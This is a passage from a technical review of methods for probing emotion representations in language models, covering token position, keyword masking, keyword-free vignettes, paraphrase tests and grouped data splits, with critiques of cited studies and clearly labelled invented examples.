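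At the final layer, the model rescales this vector and computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The model's weights for the emotion words are therefore already a linear probe, which is as accurate as the model's answers. If a trained probe at this position does no better than those answers, it adds nothing to what the output already shows.

A model's answer can be present well before the final layer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. They copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from a run with the tasks in the opposite order into the current run, which reversed the choice in 57% of cases. When they copied one layer at a time, only copying at layers 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices.

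Part of what they had copied was the position of the preferred option. In a smaller set of prompts, copying reversed 84% of choices when the tasks stayed the same, and 31% when both tasks in the receiving prompt were unrelated to the originals. An emotion prompt with lettered options could have the same problem, because a probe might learn which letter the model is about to answer. Shuffling the options for each text prevents this.

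Testing the probe on texts that the model answers wrongly can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the model gives the wrong emotion for 240 of 800 texts. If a probe trained on the correct labels repeats the model's wrong answer on 190 of the 240, it mostly follows the model's answer. If the probe instead gives the correct label on 90 of them, the activations contain information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. The data of Tak and colleagues can't be used for this comparison because they include only correct answers.

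Another solution is to put the question after the text and read only the text's own tokens, which the question can't affect because it comes later. But the probe then also loses any information the question would have helped the model make explicit, and with it the high late-layer accuracy that Maheswaran and Desarkar found on tweets.

### The user's emotion or the assistant's

In a conversation, moving the probe by a few tokens can change whose emotion it reads. In the eight messages where Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "loving" direction rise before the reply, the user's emotion differs from the tone of a suitable reply. One user, for example, has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The researchers compared the activations of the emotion directions at the end of the user's statement with those at the colon after "Assistant". The correlation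 was only 0.11. (Each message ends with "What do you think?", and the paper is inconsistent about the user's position: the text describes a full stop near the end of the message, while a caption calls it the final token.)

The model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply. Activations at the colon correlated with the average activation over the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's statement. Activations at the colon therefore reflect the coming reply more than they reflect the user.

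The value of 0.11 can't be assumed to be typical of conversations, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose the eight messages as cases where user and assistant should differ, which made a low correlation likely. The three correlations are also barely consistent with each other. Given 0.11 and 0.87, the third can be at most about 0.59, so the two analyses may have used different sets of emotions.

An informal replication found a correlation of 0.63 in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, compared with 0.11 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shared variance is about 40% in Llama and 1% in Claude. A probe applied just before the reply in Llama would therefore measure a mixture of the user's emotion and the assistant's. A researcher who wants to measure only one of these needs to repeat the comparison in the model they use.

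Researchers can also separate the speakers without changing the token position. Sofroniew and colleagues also generated dialogues in which the user's and assistant's emotions varied independently. For each emotion, they computed one direction for the person speaking at a given token and another for the other person. The two directions were nearly at right angles. It made little difference whether the speaker was the user or the assistant, and the same pattern appeared with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

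The directions computed from stories are closer to the directions for the current speaker's emotion. On the assistant's reply, they will mostly measure the emotion of the reply. To track the user's emotion during the reply, it is better to fit a separate probe on the reply's tokens, with the user's emotion as the label.

### How long the user's emotion stays readable

Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B reply to emotional messages in up to 512 tokens. They trained a probe to predict the user's emotion from a single token of the reply and that token's distance from the start. They measured the probe's accuracy over the first 400 tokens and found that the emotion could be detected for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded faster.

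Their probe is a two-layer network, so these results do not show that a linear probe could do the same. They also don't show that the model maintains a lasting record of the user's emotion. Attention can retrieve the message at any later token, and the reply itself contains clues, since a paragraph of consolation suggests a sad user. A classifier given only the words of the reply so far would show how much of the results those clues explain.

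The labels are also uncertain, because Qwen3-32B assigned them. The paper's example of a "sadness" message describes some things as "so beautiful" and the recipient as "amazing".

Using a chat template, which puts markers around each message, can also raise a probe's accuracy. Zhang and Zhong probed the last token in seven instruction-tuned models, with and without the template. Accuracy was higher with the template in all seven, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. For Llama 3.2-3B, it rose from 71.5% to 76.7%. Without the template, all three Llama models did worse than their base versions. Chat models rarely receive bare text, so probing without the template may underestimate what they represent. Because the template changed both the probed token and its context, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

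### Two scans of positions near the end

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, probed more locations in the model than most studies. They told Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 to maximise its points, and added either that choosing 3 would cause pain of a stated intensity or that choosing 2 would cause pleasure of a stated intensity. In each of the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, they probed four kinds of activation at the last five token positions: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after the layer.

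Every prompt ends with the same words, so the identity of the last tokens can't distinguish pain from pleasure, but the probes separated the two perfectly at the last token from the first layer's attention output onwards. This shows that attention can copy a word such as "pain" forward as early as the first layer, but it isn't evidence that the probes detect anything beyond the word. Bianco and Shiller report an AUROC of 0.741 for their lexical baseline, after reversing a score of 0.259. A working baseline should reach 1.00, because each prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure".

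Intensity seemed easier to predict slightly before the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the best R² for pleasure (the share of variance in intensity that the probe explained) was 0.641 at the last token and 0.813 one token earlier. For pain, the best R² rose from 0.652 to 0.711 when the search included earlier positions. Some increase was likely anyway, because the second search covered five positions instead of one, so its best score could not be lower. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them, and with only ten numerical intensities each for pain and pleasure, a close fit means little.

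Gilg and colleagues give better evidence because they used held-out tasks. Their label was how strongly the model prefers a task, estimated from its choices between pairs of tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, they compared three token positions (the end-of-turn token, the marker that names the assistant's role, and the last token before the reply) with the average over the words of the task. The three positions were within 0.01 of each other in their correlation with the preferences, and the average was visibly worse. They did not test the average in their other model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

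From about layer 26, the three markers gave nearly the same direction, so the choice hardly mattered. The advantage over averaging may not carry over to emotion in texts. The end of a prompt is well placed to reflect a preference, which concerns what the model will do next, but the emotion in a review can be spread over all its sentences.

### Choosing position and layer together

Because late tokens may need more layers to collect the relevant information, the best layer for one position can be wrong for another. A reasonable procedure is:

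1. Match the position to the person whose emotion the label describes. For the user's emotion, start with the tokens of the user's message. For the tone of the coming reply, start with the last token before it.
2. Pick two or three candidate positions before looking at any scores. For plain texts, the last content token and the average over all content tokens are enough to begin with.
3. Run a layer sweep for each candidate and plot one curve per position.
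4. Choose the position together with a plateau layer, on the validation texts. If two positions are about equally good, take the one that will be available wherever the probe is to be used.

Trying more positions inflates the best score further, but only slightly. Under the earlier assumptions of 800 texts and errors correlated at 0.8, the best score among 28 equally good layers is on average 1.5 points too high. With three positions at each layer, it is on average 1.9 points too high.

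Before trusting the result, it helps to print the token the code selected for each of twenty texts, because the "last" token can be padding when short texts are padded to a common length. Another useful check is to test the probe, without refitting it, on a changed prompt template, such as one with a reworded instruction or no system message. If accuracy drops, refitting the probe on the new template shows whether the information is still there, just as refitting does when a probe is moved to another layer.

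Text length can affect a probe's scores under any pooling method. In Zhang and Zhong's corpus, the median text has 12 words for surprise and 27 for sadness, so a probe could separate these two partly by length. If the average includes the opening marker, it contains that marker's constant vector divided by the number of tokens, which directly encodes length. If the highest token score is used, longer texts score higher by chance. For independent noise, the expected maximum is 2.4σ over 80 tokens and 3.0σ over 400. Comparing scores on neutral texts of different lengths reveals these effects. Averaging from the 50th token, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their stories, is impossible for GoEmotions comments, which have at most 30 tokens.

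Final punctuation matters most when the probe uses the last content token. If joyful texts often end in an exclamation mark and sad ones in a full stop, a probe can separate them by the mark alone. To measure this, researchers can fit the same probe to the last token's initial vector, which encodes only which token it is, so any score above chance comes entirely from how the texts end. They can then give every text the same final full stop and rerun the model to see how much accuracy remains.

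## Removing the emotion words

A researcher can end every text with the same full stop, but emotion words are harder to control for because they are also part of what a text conveys. When a probe labels "I was devastated by the loss" as sadness, it may be using the model's representation of the writer's situation or only detecting the word "devastated". Either would produce the same label, so high accuracy on texts that name their emotion doesn't show which one the probe is doing.

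The narrow form of the keyword explanation is that the probe detects emotion names and their synonyms. The broad form is that it also detects words that often accompany an emotion, such as "funeral" or "award". Researchers can test the narrow form in three ways, from weakest to strongest: comparing the probe with a lexical baseline, masking the emotion words, or using texts that never contained any. Even those texts can include words like "funeral", so they leave much of the broad form untested.

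### Comparing with a lexical baseline

Comparing a probe with a lexical baseline is the weakest test because the emotion words are still in the text. The ten-emotion probe of Bollepally and colleagues was 63.6% accurate, compared with 54.6% for a word-count classifier, but a probe could gain those nine points just by detecting emotion words better. A word-count classifier treats "heartbroken" and "devastated" as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one from texts that contain the other. A probe trained on one can recognise the other if their vectors in the model are similar.

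Similarity between words probably explains little of the gain. The probe on the initial token vectors can use that similarity but not context, and it scored only 54.5%.

### Masking the emotion words

Masking replaces each emotion word with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The researcher then has to run the model again on the edited text, because in the original run attention copied information about the emotion words into the vectors of later tokens. Leaving the vector for "devastated" out of an average does not remove that information.

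A keyword test needs to mask every emotion word, whoever it describes. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) masks only emotions that writers attribute to themselves. Its algorithm looks for "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, with up to three other words in between. It masks "angry" in "I have felt extremely angry" but leaves "sad" in "I feel he was sad", because "sad" describes someone else. The researchers also reviewed the posts by hand. Masking only self-attributed emotions suits a study of writers' feelings, but a probe could still use the emotion words that remain.

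Other work masked these words in the training data to test how much classifiers depend on them. *A Weakly Supervised Dataset of Fine-Grained Emotions in Portuguese* (2021) used emotion words both to collect its texts and to label them, so its classifiers could succeed by memorising the words. The researchers trained one classifier on the original texts, one with the words masked in 30% of the examples for each emotion, and one with the words masked in every example.

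One of their examples shows a limit of masking. The original text means roughly "I'm outraged, and not just a little!" Without "outraged", nothing indicates which emotion the writer feels. A human reader would fail on the masked version too, so a probe's failure does not necessarily show an objectionable reliance on keywords. The drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with human accuracy on the same masked texts.

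In many texts, though, the remaining words are enough to identify the emotion. In a 2018 shared task, the organisers removed an emotion word from each tweet, and 30 teams had to predict which of six emotions it conveyed. The removed words included "sad", "happy", "disgusted", "surprised", "angry", "afraid" and their synonyms (*IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, 2018). *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the winning system, which had a macro-F1 of 0.7145. Guessing among six equally common classes would score about 0.17. The winning classifier included language models, which suit the task because they learn to do something close to filling a gap in a tweet. A probe can therefore do well on masked text if the model has, in effect, guessed the missing word.

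The placeholder can reveal the label. Suppose a word list matches something in 90% of texts about gratitude but in only 20% of texts about grief. If the two classes are equally common, a probe that detects only the placeholder will be right 85% of the time. Masking an ordinary word in every text that has no emotion word removes this cue.

Masking also damages the text, so a second control masks the same number of ordinary words in the texts that contain emotion words. If accuracy falls by 12 points with the emotion words masked and by 3 points with the ordinary words masked, about 9 of those 12 points are due to losing the emotion words.

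The original probe may fail on masked texts only because it relied on the emotion word as the easiest cue. Refitting the probe on the masked texts shows whether the activations still contain other information about the emotion, as it does after a change of layer or prompt template.

Rewriting a text can remove its emotion words without leaving placeholders. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) used a language model to delete phrases such as "with a mix of amusement and concern" from narratives while keeping every action and event. The model left narratives without such phrases unchanged. In a probing study this would be a problem, because only the texts that originally contained explicit emotion would pick up the model's style. Having the model rewrite every text would solve it.

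### Keeman's keyword-free vignettes

The strongest of the three tests uses texts written without emotion words from the start. Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* uses 96 such vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions, spread over three topic domains. This set is earlier and smaller than AIPsy-Affect. Each vignette has a matched neutral text. One vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat.

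For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from crowd-enVENT, ten per emotion. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All texts went into the two-example prompt of Tak and colleagues, and the probes used the activations at the colon after "Answer". Keeman fitted logistic regressions at every layer with five-fold cross-validation and reported the best layer:

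| Model | Emotional or neutral, vignettes | Reaches ceiling at | Eight emotions, keyword texts | Eight emotions, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B Instruct | 1.000 | layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.000 | layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B Instruct | 1.000 | layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
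| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes with an almost perfect AUROC, which they reached within the first 9% to 38% of the network. For the eight emotions, the AUROC was 1.1% to 1.9% lower on the vignettes than on the keyword texts in the larger models, and 4.6% to 6.6% lower in the two 1B models.

Keeman concludes that the models have two mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects that something emotional is happening and does not need keywords, while "emotion categorization" identifies the emotion and partly depends on keywords. Keeman declares the keyword-spotting hypothesis falsified.

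The worked examples in the prompt contain keywords that could have influenced the result. When Keeman removed the examples for Llama 1B Instruct, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 for emotional against neutral and rose from 0.934 to 0.938 for the eight emotions, so the signal evidently did not come from the examples. However, the model is still prompted to name an emotion, so the probe at the colon may be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

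### Small drops in AUROC, large drops in accuracy

When AUROC is near 1, a small drop in it can correspond to a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a probe's eight scores for a text are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the score for the correct emotion is higher on average. An AUROC of 0.999 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 99%, and 0.933 to about 74%, so the 6.6% loss in Llama 1B Instruct would be a loss of about 25 percentage points of accuracy. The best result on the vignettes, 0.989, would correspond to an accuracy of about 94%.

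Keeman also compares the eight-class AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy, not AUROC, so the scores are closer to chance than this comparison suggests.

With only 12 vignettes per emotion, the uncertainty is considerable. The reported 95% interval for Llama 1B Instruct is 0.904 to 0.963. For Llama 8B base, the interval extends to 1.003. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the method used to compute the intervals works poorly near that limit.

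A single representation could explain the gap between the two tasks if it separates the emotions from each other less widely than it separates emotional from neutral text. Choosing among eight emotions is also harder than telling emotional from neutral text, and the probe had 12 examples of each emotion to learn from instead of 96 emotional texts. The gap is therefore not evidence of two mechanisms.

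### What the transfer tests add

A probe fitted on vignettes cannot show what a probe fitted on ordinary data has learned. Keeman therefore also applied each eight-emotion probe to the other set without refitting it. In the table below, the figures in brackets are the loss compared with a probe fitted on the same kind of text as the test:

| Model | Trained on keyword texts, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on keyword texts |
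|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.809 (−0.124) | 0.924 (−0.075) |
| Llama 1B base | 0.852 (−0.102) | 0.961 (−0.039) |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.925 (−0.056) | 0.950 (−0.050) |
| Llama 8B base | 0.927 (−0.061) | 0.947 (−0.053) |
| Gemma 9B Instruct | 0.921 (−0.066) | 0.956 (−0.044) |
| Gemma 9B base | 0.943 (−0.046) | 0.958 (−0.042) |

Transfer from vignettes to keyword texts worked better in every model. Keeman takes this to mean that vignettes teach the probe a purer emotion signal, while keyword texts teach it to rely partly on words. But the keyword texts are also easier for any probe. The losses in brackets allow for this, and in the 8B and 9B models they are nearly the same in both directions. Only the 1B models still show a clear asymmetry. (For Llama 8B, another table in the paper gives 0.917 and 0.904 for the transfer to vignettes, so differences of a point or two are not reliable.)

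The labels may also account for some of the loss. Keeman matched everyday emotions in the keyword texts to intense ones in the vignettes, so the probe had to learn to recognise admiration from texts about trust. Crowd-enVENT has no label for anticipation, so the ten texts with that label must have got it some other way.

### Vivid texts without emotion

The emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral versions, so a probe might separate them by detail rather than emotion. Keeman tested this with 24 vivid texts on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, averaging 104.5 words, compared with 115.8 for the emotional vignettes. The probe in Llama 1B Instruct classified none of them as emotional. It gave them a mean probability of 0.04 of being emotional, and the highest was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

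This is good evidence against the idea that the probe responds to any vivid text, at least in that model. With 24 texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. The paper's comparison with the emotional vignettes, which scored 0.999, overstates the margin because the probe had been trained on those vignettes. Like the vivid narratives in AIPsy-Affect, these texts leave open whether the probe responds to conflict between people.

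At layer 0, the vivid texts had a higher mean probability, 0.32. Keeman describes the probe there as a bag-of-words classifier and argues that later layers resolve what word statistics cannot. But before any attention, the colon has the same vector in every prompt, so a probe reading it would score every text the same, and only some of the vivid texts scored above 0.5. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, the vectors of an identical last token overlap at first and separate only in deeper layers. Keeman's "layer 0" may therefore be the output of the first layer.

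### Clustering by text set

Keeman also asked whether activations group together by emotion or by text set. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a text's average distance to the other texts in its group, and b is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group, its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The averages at each model's best layer were:

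| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by text set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama 1B base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Llama 8B base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Gemma 9B Instruct | 0.038 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 9B base | 0.089 | 0.072 |

In four of the six models, the activations cluster more by text set than by emotion. But all the scores are low, and the two columns are not quite comparable. With eight emotions, b is the distance to the nearest of seven other groups, so it tends to be smaller than when there is only one other group. A probe can still have a high AUROC when the silhouette is low, because the silhouette weights every dimension equally, while the probe can give more weight to the few that matter.

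The kind of text can account for more variation than the emotion does. If the examples of one emotion come mostly from short reports and those of another mostly from stories, a probe may separate reports from stories rather than the two emotions.

Keeman also tested whether vignettes of the same emotion resemble each other across topic domains more than they resemble vignettes of other emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction. Grief had uncorrected p-values of 0.006 and 0.004 in two models, but 48 tests would produce about 0.5 p-values below 0.01 by chance, on average. The tests had low power, so the lack of significant results doesn't show that topic dominates.

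### Is keyword-spotting refuted?

The difference between keyword texts and vignettes does not measure the effect of keywords alone, because the crowdworkers' reports also differ from the vignettes in length, narrator and author. Any of these differences could make the vignettes harder or easier to classify.

A cleaner experiment would make two copies of each vignette and add a sentence such as "He was furious" to one and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other, so that only the keyword differs. Researchers could also make a comparison within one genre by sorting the Crowd-enVENT texts by whether they contain an emotion word and comparing the probe's accuracy on the two groups. One text in that dataset, "A housemate came at me with a knife," contains no emotion word, although Keeman writes that all existing studies use texts that signal emotion through explicit vocabulary.

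The cross-validation may also put related texts in both the training and test sets. Keeman describes the folds only as stratified, which keeps class proportions similar across folds, and does not mention keeping related texts together. Each combination of emotion and domain has four vignettes. If folds are assigned randomly, an average of about 2.6 of the other three are in the training set when one is held out. A probe could then recognise a bereavement story from details it shares with similar stories, such as urns and empty chairs. Training on two domains and testing on the third would prevent this. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) similarly splits single words so that related forms and meanings don't appear on both sides.

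Splitting matched pairs probably did not inflate the perfect scores for emotional against neutral, because a near-copy with the opposite label tends to mislead a probe. If the scores are not due to emotion, the author's writing habits may explain them. In the college-fund pair from Keeman's later battery, the rage version has eight sentences and the neutral version has six, although their lengths differ by only one word. If short sentences are common in the emotional vignettes, a probe could use them to tell emotional from neutral.

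Situational words could also explain the probes' success, since Keeman checked these vignettes only with fixed word lists, not with a trained baseline. The emotion list had 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and no categories for admiration or vigilance, two of the eight target emotions. The probes' success in early layers also fits this explanation, because words are easy to detect there.

The paper's causal evidence is hard to interpret. Keeman copied activations from keyword texts into runs on vignettes. This succeeded in 17 of 17 cases when the emotions differed, and in at most 7 of 8 when they were the same, at the best layers. Keeman takes this as proof that the copied activations carry a general signal of emotional importance rather than a particular emotion. But the paper defines success as the model's answer shifting towards the source text's emotion, which would mean that the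 particular emotion did transfer. The difference between 17 of 17 and 7 of 8 could also easily be due to chance.

The transfer result from keyword texts to vignettes is much more convincing. A probe that detected only emotion names would find none in the vignettes and should have an AUROC near 0.5, but the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.94. The folds don't affect this result because the training and test texts come from separate sets. The differences in length, narrator and author would normally make transfer harder. The narrow keyword explanation is therefore very probably false for probes of this kind in these six models, although performance drops enough in the 1B models to suggest that their probes rely partly on the words.

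The probe may still be transferring by recognising related words, since keyword texts about sadness often describe deaths and illness, and the grief vignettes may too. As a simple baseline, a researcher could average the initial token vectors in each of the 80 keyword texts, fit the same classifier to these averages, and apply it to the 96 vignettes. If it also reached 0.9, word similarity would be enough to explain the transfer. If it stayed near 0.6, the models' later layers would have to be combining the words into something closer to the situation.

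## Testing a probe with paraphrases

A paraphrase test rewords a text but keeps the situation it describes. If a probe labels "I was furious when someone broke my window" as anger and a reworded version as sadness, its label depended on wording that should not matter.

Researchers can use paraphrases to test a probe or to train a new one. To test a probe, they reword the test texts and count how often its predictions change, without refitting it. In paraphrase augmentation, they add reworded texts with unchanged labels to the training data and fit a new probe. If the new probe is more stable than the old one, the activations contained a direction that depends less on wording, but this is not evidence that the old probe had found that direction.

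Paraphrases keep the same topic. Every version of the example still mentions a broken window, so a probe that has only learned to link broken windows with anger would pass the test.

### Making the paraphrases

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used three kinds of rewording that also suit emotion texts: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. For emotion, it is worth adding a version without the emotion word and a version from a second paraphrase generator. This gives six versions of each source text, as in this made-up set:

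| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source text | I was furious when someone broke my window with a soccer ball. |
| Lexical | I was livid when somebody smashed my window with a football. |
| Structural | Someone broke my window with a soccer ball, and I was furious. |
| Back-translated | I got very angry when someone broke my window with a football. |
| Without the emotion word | Someone broke my window with a soccer ball. |
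| Second generator | Whoever put that soccer ball through my window made me furious. |

The back-translated version is milder than the source because it replaces "furious" with "very angry". This hardly matters for a probe that separates anger from sadness. But "angry" and "furious" are separate labels among the ten emotions of Bollepally and colleagues, so for a probe that uses those labels, a change in prediction here would be correct.

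Readers who have not seen the labels should therefore name the emotion in each version and rate its intensity. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a related check on model-written stories rather than paraphrases. Its author read 300 stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. One of the other two was meant to show a perplexed character but showed a guilty one. With only one reader, the paper could not measure agreement between readers.

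An automatic check takes less work. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make decisions about eye diseases. They used a language model to turn structured findings into clinical notes, used a separate call to extract the findings again, and kept only the notes from which it recovered every finding exactly. A similar filter for emotion could use a second model to name the emotion and its intensity in each paraphrase. But it would also discard texts with a subtle emotion, which would make the remaining test easier.

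The test uses a second generator because a probe can adapt to one language model's habits of phrasing. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly used stories from two generators to separate properties of the model they studied from quirks of the stories. Keeping one generator's text out of the training data shows whether the probe is also stable on a style it has not seen.

### Keeping all versions on one side of the split

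Suppose that a researcher makes six versions of every source text and then divides all the texts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For a given test item, each of its five siblings has a 20% chance of also landing in the test set. The chance that all five do is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

About 99.97% of test items therefore have at least one sibling with the same label in the training set. The probe can classify them correctly by detecting the window and the ball. Even with only two versions per source text, 80% of test items would have their sibling in the training set.

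A grouped split prevents this. The researcher assigns each source text to the training or test set, then puts all its paraphrases in the same set. The folds for choosing λ, the layer and the token position need the same grouping. Liu and colleagues kept every variant and paraphrase of a case in one split, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes whether a model's answers are correct, grouped its folds by question.

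Near-copies can also arise by accident. In one of Zolfaghari's control experiments, some short or formulaic answers produced identical averaged activations, and ordinary folds put copies in both the training and test data. Keeping duplicates in the same fold removed this leak. The AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00, so the duplicates had not caused the high score in that case.

A researcher can measure the size of a leak by giving each source text a random label and using that label for all its versions. The probe should score at chance with a grouped split. Any score above chance with a random split comes from recognising source texts, which the ordinary shuffled-label control would miss.

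Paraphrases also make a test set look larger than it is. A test set with 400 sources and six versions of each has 2,400 texts. If the probe's errors on versions of the same source have a correlation of 0.8, these texts are equivalent to only 2,400 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 480 independent texts. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole sources rather than individual texts.

### Three measures of stability

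The accuracy gap is the probe's accuracy on the original texts minus its accuracy on their paraphrases. Both figures have to come from the same source texts, or the gap will include differences in difficulty between the two sets.

The flip share is the share of sources for which the probe's prediction changes on at least one paraphrase. It can be high even when the accuracy gap is zero, because corrected predictions can offset new errors. It rises with the number of paraphrases per source. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the prediction, 10% of sources would flip with one paraphrase and 41% with five.

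The third measure uses the probe's raw scores, which makes it useful when accuracy is near 100% and few predictions flip. The within-source variance, W, is the variance of the scores among versions of the same source, averaged over sources. The between-source variance, S, describes how much sources with the same emotion differ. With k versions of each source, it is

S = (variance of the source averages) − W/k

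The subtraction is needed because an average over k versions still contains some variation from wording. Suppose the anger scores of angry texts have a within-source variance of 0.60 and the averages over six versions have a variance of 0.50. Then S is 0.40, and wording accounts for 60% of the variance among angry texts.

### An invented comparison of three training sets

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains three probes for the same six emotions:

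- The first uses 600 original texts.
- The second uses those 600 texts and five paraphrases of each, or 3,600 texts in all.
- The third uses 3,600 different source texts and no paraphrases.

The test set has 400 other sources, each with its original text and one paraphrase from a generator that supplied no training data.

| Training set | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, paraphrases | Gap | Flip share |
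|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 originals | 72% | 60% | 12 points | 26% |
| 600 originals and 3,000 paraphrases | 73% | 70% | 3 points | 13% |
| 3,600 originals | 79% | 75% | 4 points | 14% |

The first probe's prediction flipped on 104 sources. It went from right to wrong on 68, from wrong to right on 20, and from one wrong answer to another on 16. The gap is (68 − 20) / 400, or 12 points, with a standard error of about √88 / 400, or 2.3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

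Augmentation removed most of the gap but barely changed accuracy on the originals. The new sources reduced the gap nearly as much, because different texts also have different wording, and they raised accuracy on the originals by seven points. In this example, the first training set had too little variety in both wording and situations, and paraphrases could add variety only in wording.

Other results would point to other explanations:

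| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The first probe has a small gap and few flips | It is already stable under these rewordings, though it may still follow the topic |
| Augmentation closes the gap, but only for generators used in training | The new probe has adapted to their style |
| A large gap remains after augmentation | There is no stable enough linear direction at this layer and token position, or the paraphrases changed the emotion |
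| New sources help no more than paraphrases | Variety of situations was not the main problem |
| Accuracy falls only on versions without the emotion word | The probe relies on the word, or the rest of the text doesn't convey the emotion |

For the last row, human readers can decide between the two explanations.

A control can also help make the comparison fair. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) includes one in its study of robots that follow written instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered the original model's success rate by 38.0 points. After further training that included paraphrases, rewording raised the success rate by 2.0 points. The control model got the same amount of further training on only the original instructions, and rewording still lowered its success rate by 32.0 points. More training alone therefore explains about 6 points of the 40-point difference.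 The paraphrases in this test were also in the training pool, so the result doesn't show how the robot would handle unfamiliar wording.

For a linear probe, the number of training steps matters less, because fitting usually runs until the weights stop changing. The penalty needs more care because some software sums the errors over all texts instead of averaging them. Including six versions of each text then weakens the penalty, much as dividing λ by six would. Each training set should therefore have its own λ, chosen with grouped folds.

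Augmentation has also helped with wording that was not in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on notes from a single generator got much worse when the wording changed. When they included paraphrases in training, their three models scored between 95.9% and 97.3% on notes by a model family that had written none of the training notes. These were fine-tuned models rather than probes. For deception probes trained with four added writing styles, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on four other styles.

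### When a probe falls to chance on paraphrases

Zolfaghari's probe for honesty did much worse on paraphrases, but the reason is unclear. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions from the TruthfulQA dataset and one on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Zolfaghari then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart by their activations, averaged over all tokens.

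The probes' best AUROC was at least 0.9997 in each of the five models, and grouping the cross-validation folds by question lowered it by at most 0.0192. But on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and all three kinds of paraphrase. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe direction depends substantially on how the questions are phrased.

Two results suggest that something other than phrasing changed. The same probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in four models, and 0.91 in the fifth, on exam questions from seven other subjects, which differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does. The kind of paraphrase also made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 after replacing words, 0.593 after restructuring and 0.579 after back-translation. If wording were the cause, the mildest rewording should probably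 have lowered the AUROC less.

The adapters are a more likely cause. Zolfaghari reports that the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings from the main ones, because the original computing environment was lost. In a control experiment, a probe could distinguish two adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Each adapter evidently changes the activations in its own way, so a probe fitted to one pair of adapters could fail on another pair even with the original wording.

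The format may also have changed. The original samples were questions with answers, but the paper describes the test activations only as those "related to the paraphrased questions". If the answers were missing, the test averages came from questions alone, unlike the original averages.

The experiment needs a score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, with the same adapters and format. If that score were also about 0.55, paraphrasing would explain none of the drop. If it were near 1.00, Zolfaghari's conclusion would hold. Tests of emotion probes also have to run the original and reworded texts through the same model in the same prompt format.

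Despite these problems, the study illustrates that a probe relying on a style common to all the sources would still score well with grouped folds.

### What researchers have tested for emotion

No published study appears to apply a fitted emotion probe to reworded versions of its test texts and report how often the predictions change. Keeman's transfer from keyword texts to vignettes changed the situations as well as the words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Two other studies from 2026 come close to such a test.

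*TEMPER* (2026) rewrote 900 quantitative problems with an emotional framing and made neutralised and paraphrased versions. In four models, the emotional versions moved the averaged final-layer activations three to four times as far from the original as the neutralised or paraphrased versions did. A linear probe that classified the versions by type identified the emotional ones almost perfectly.

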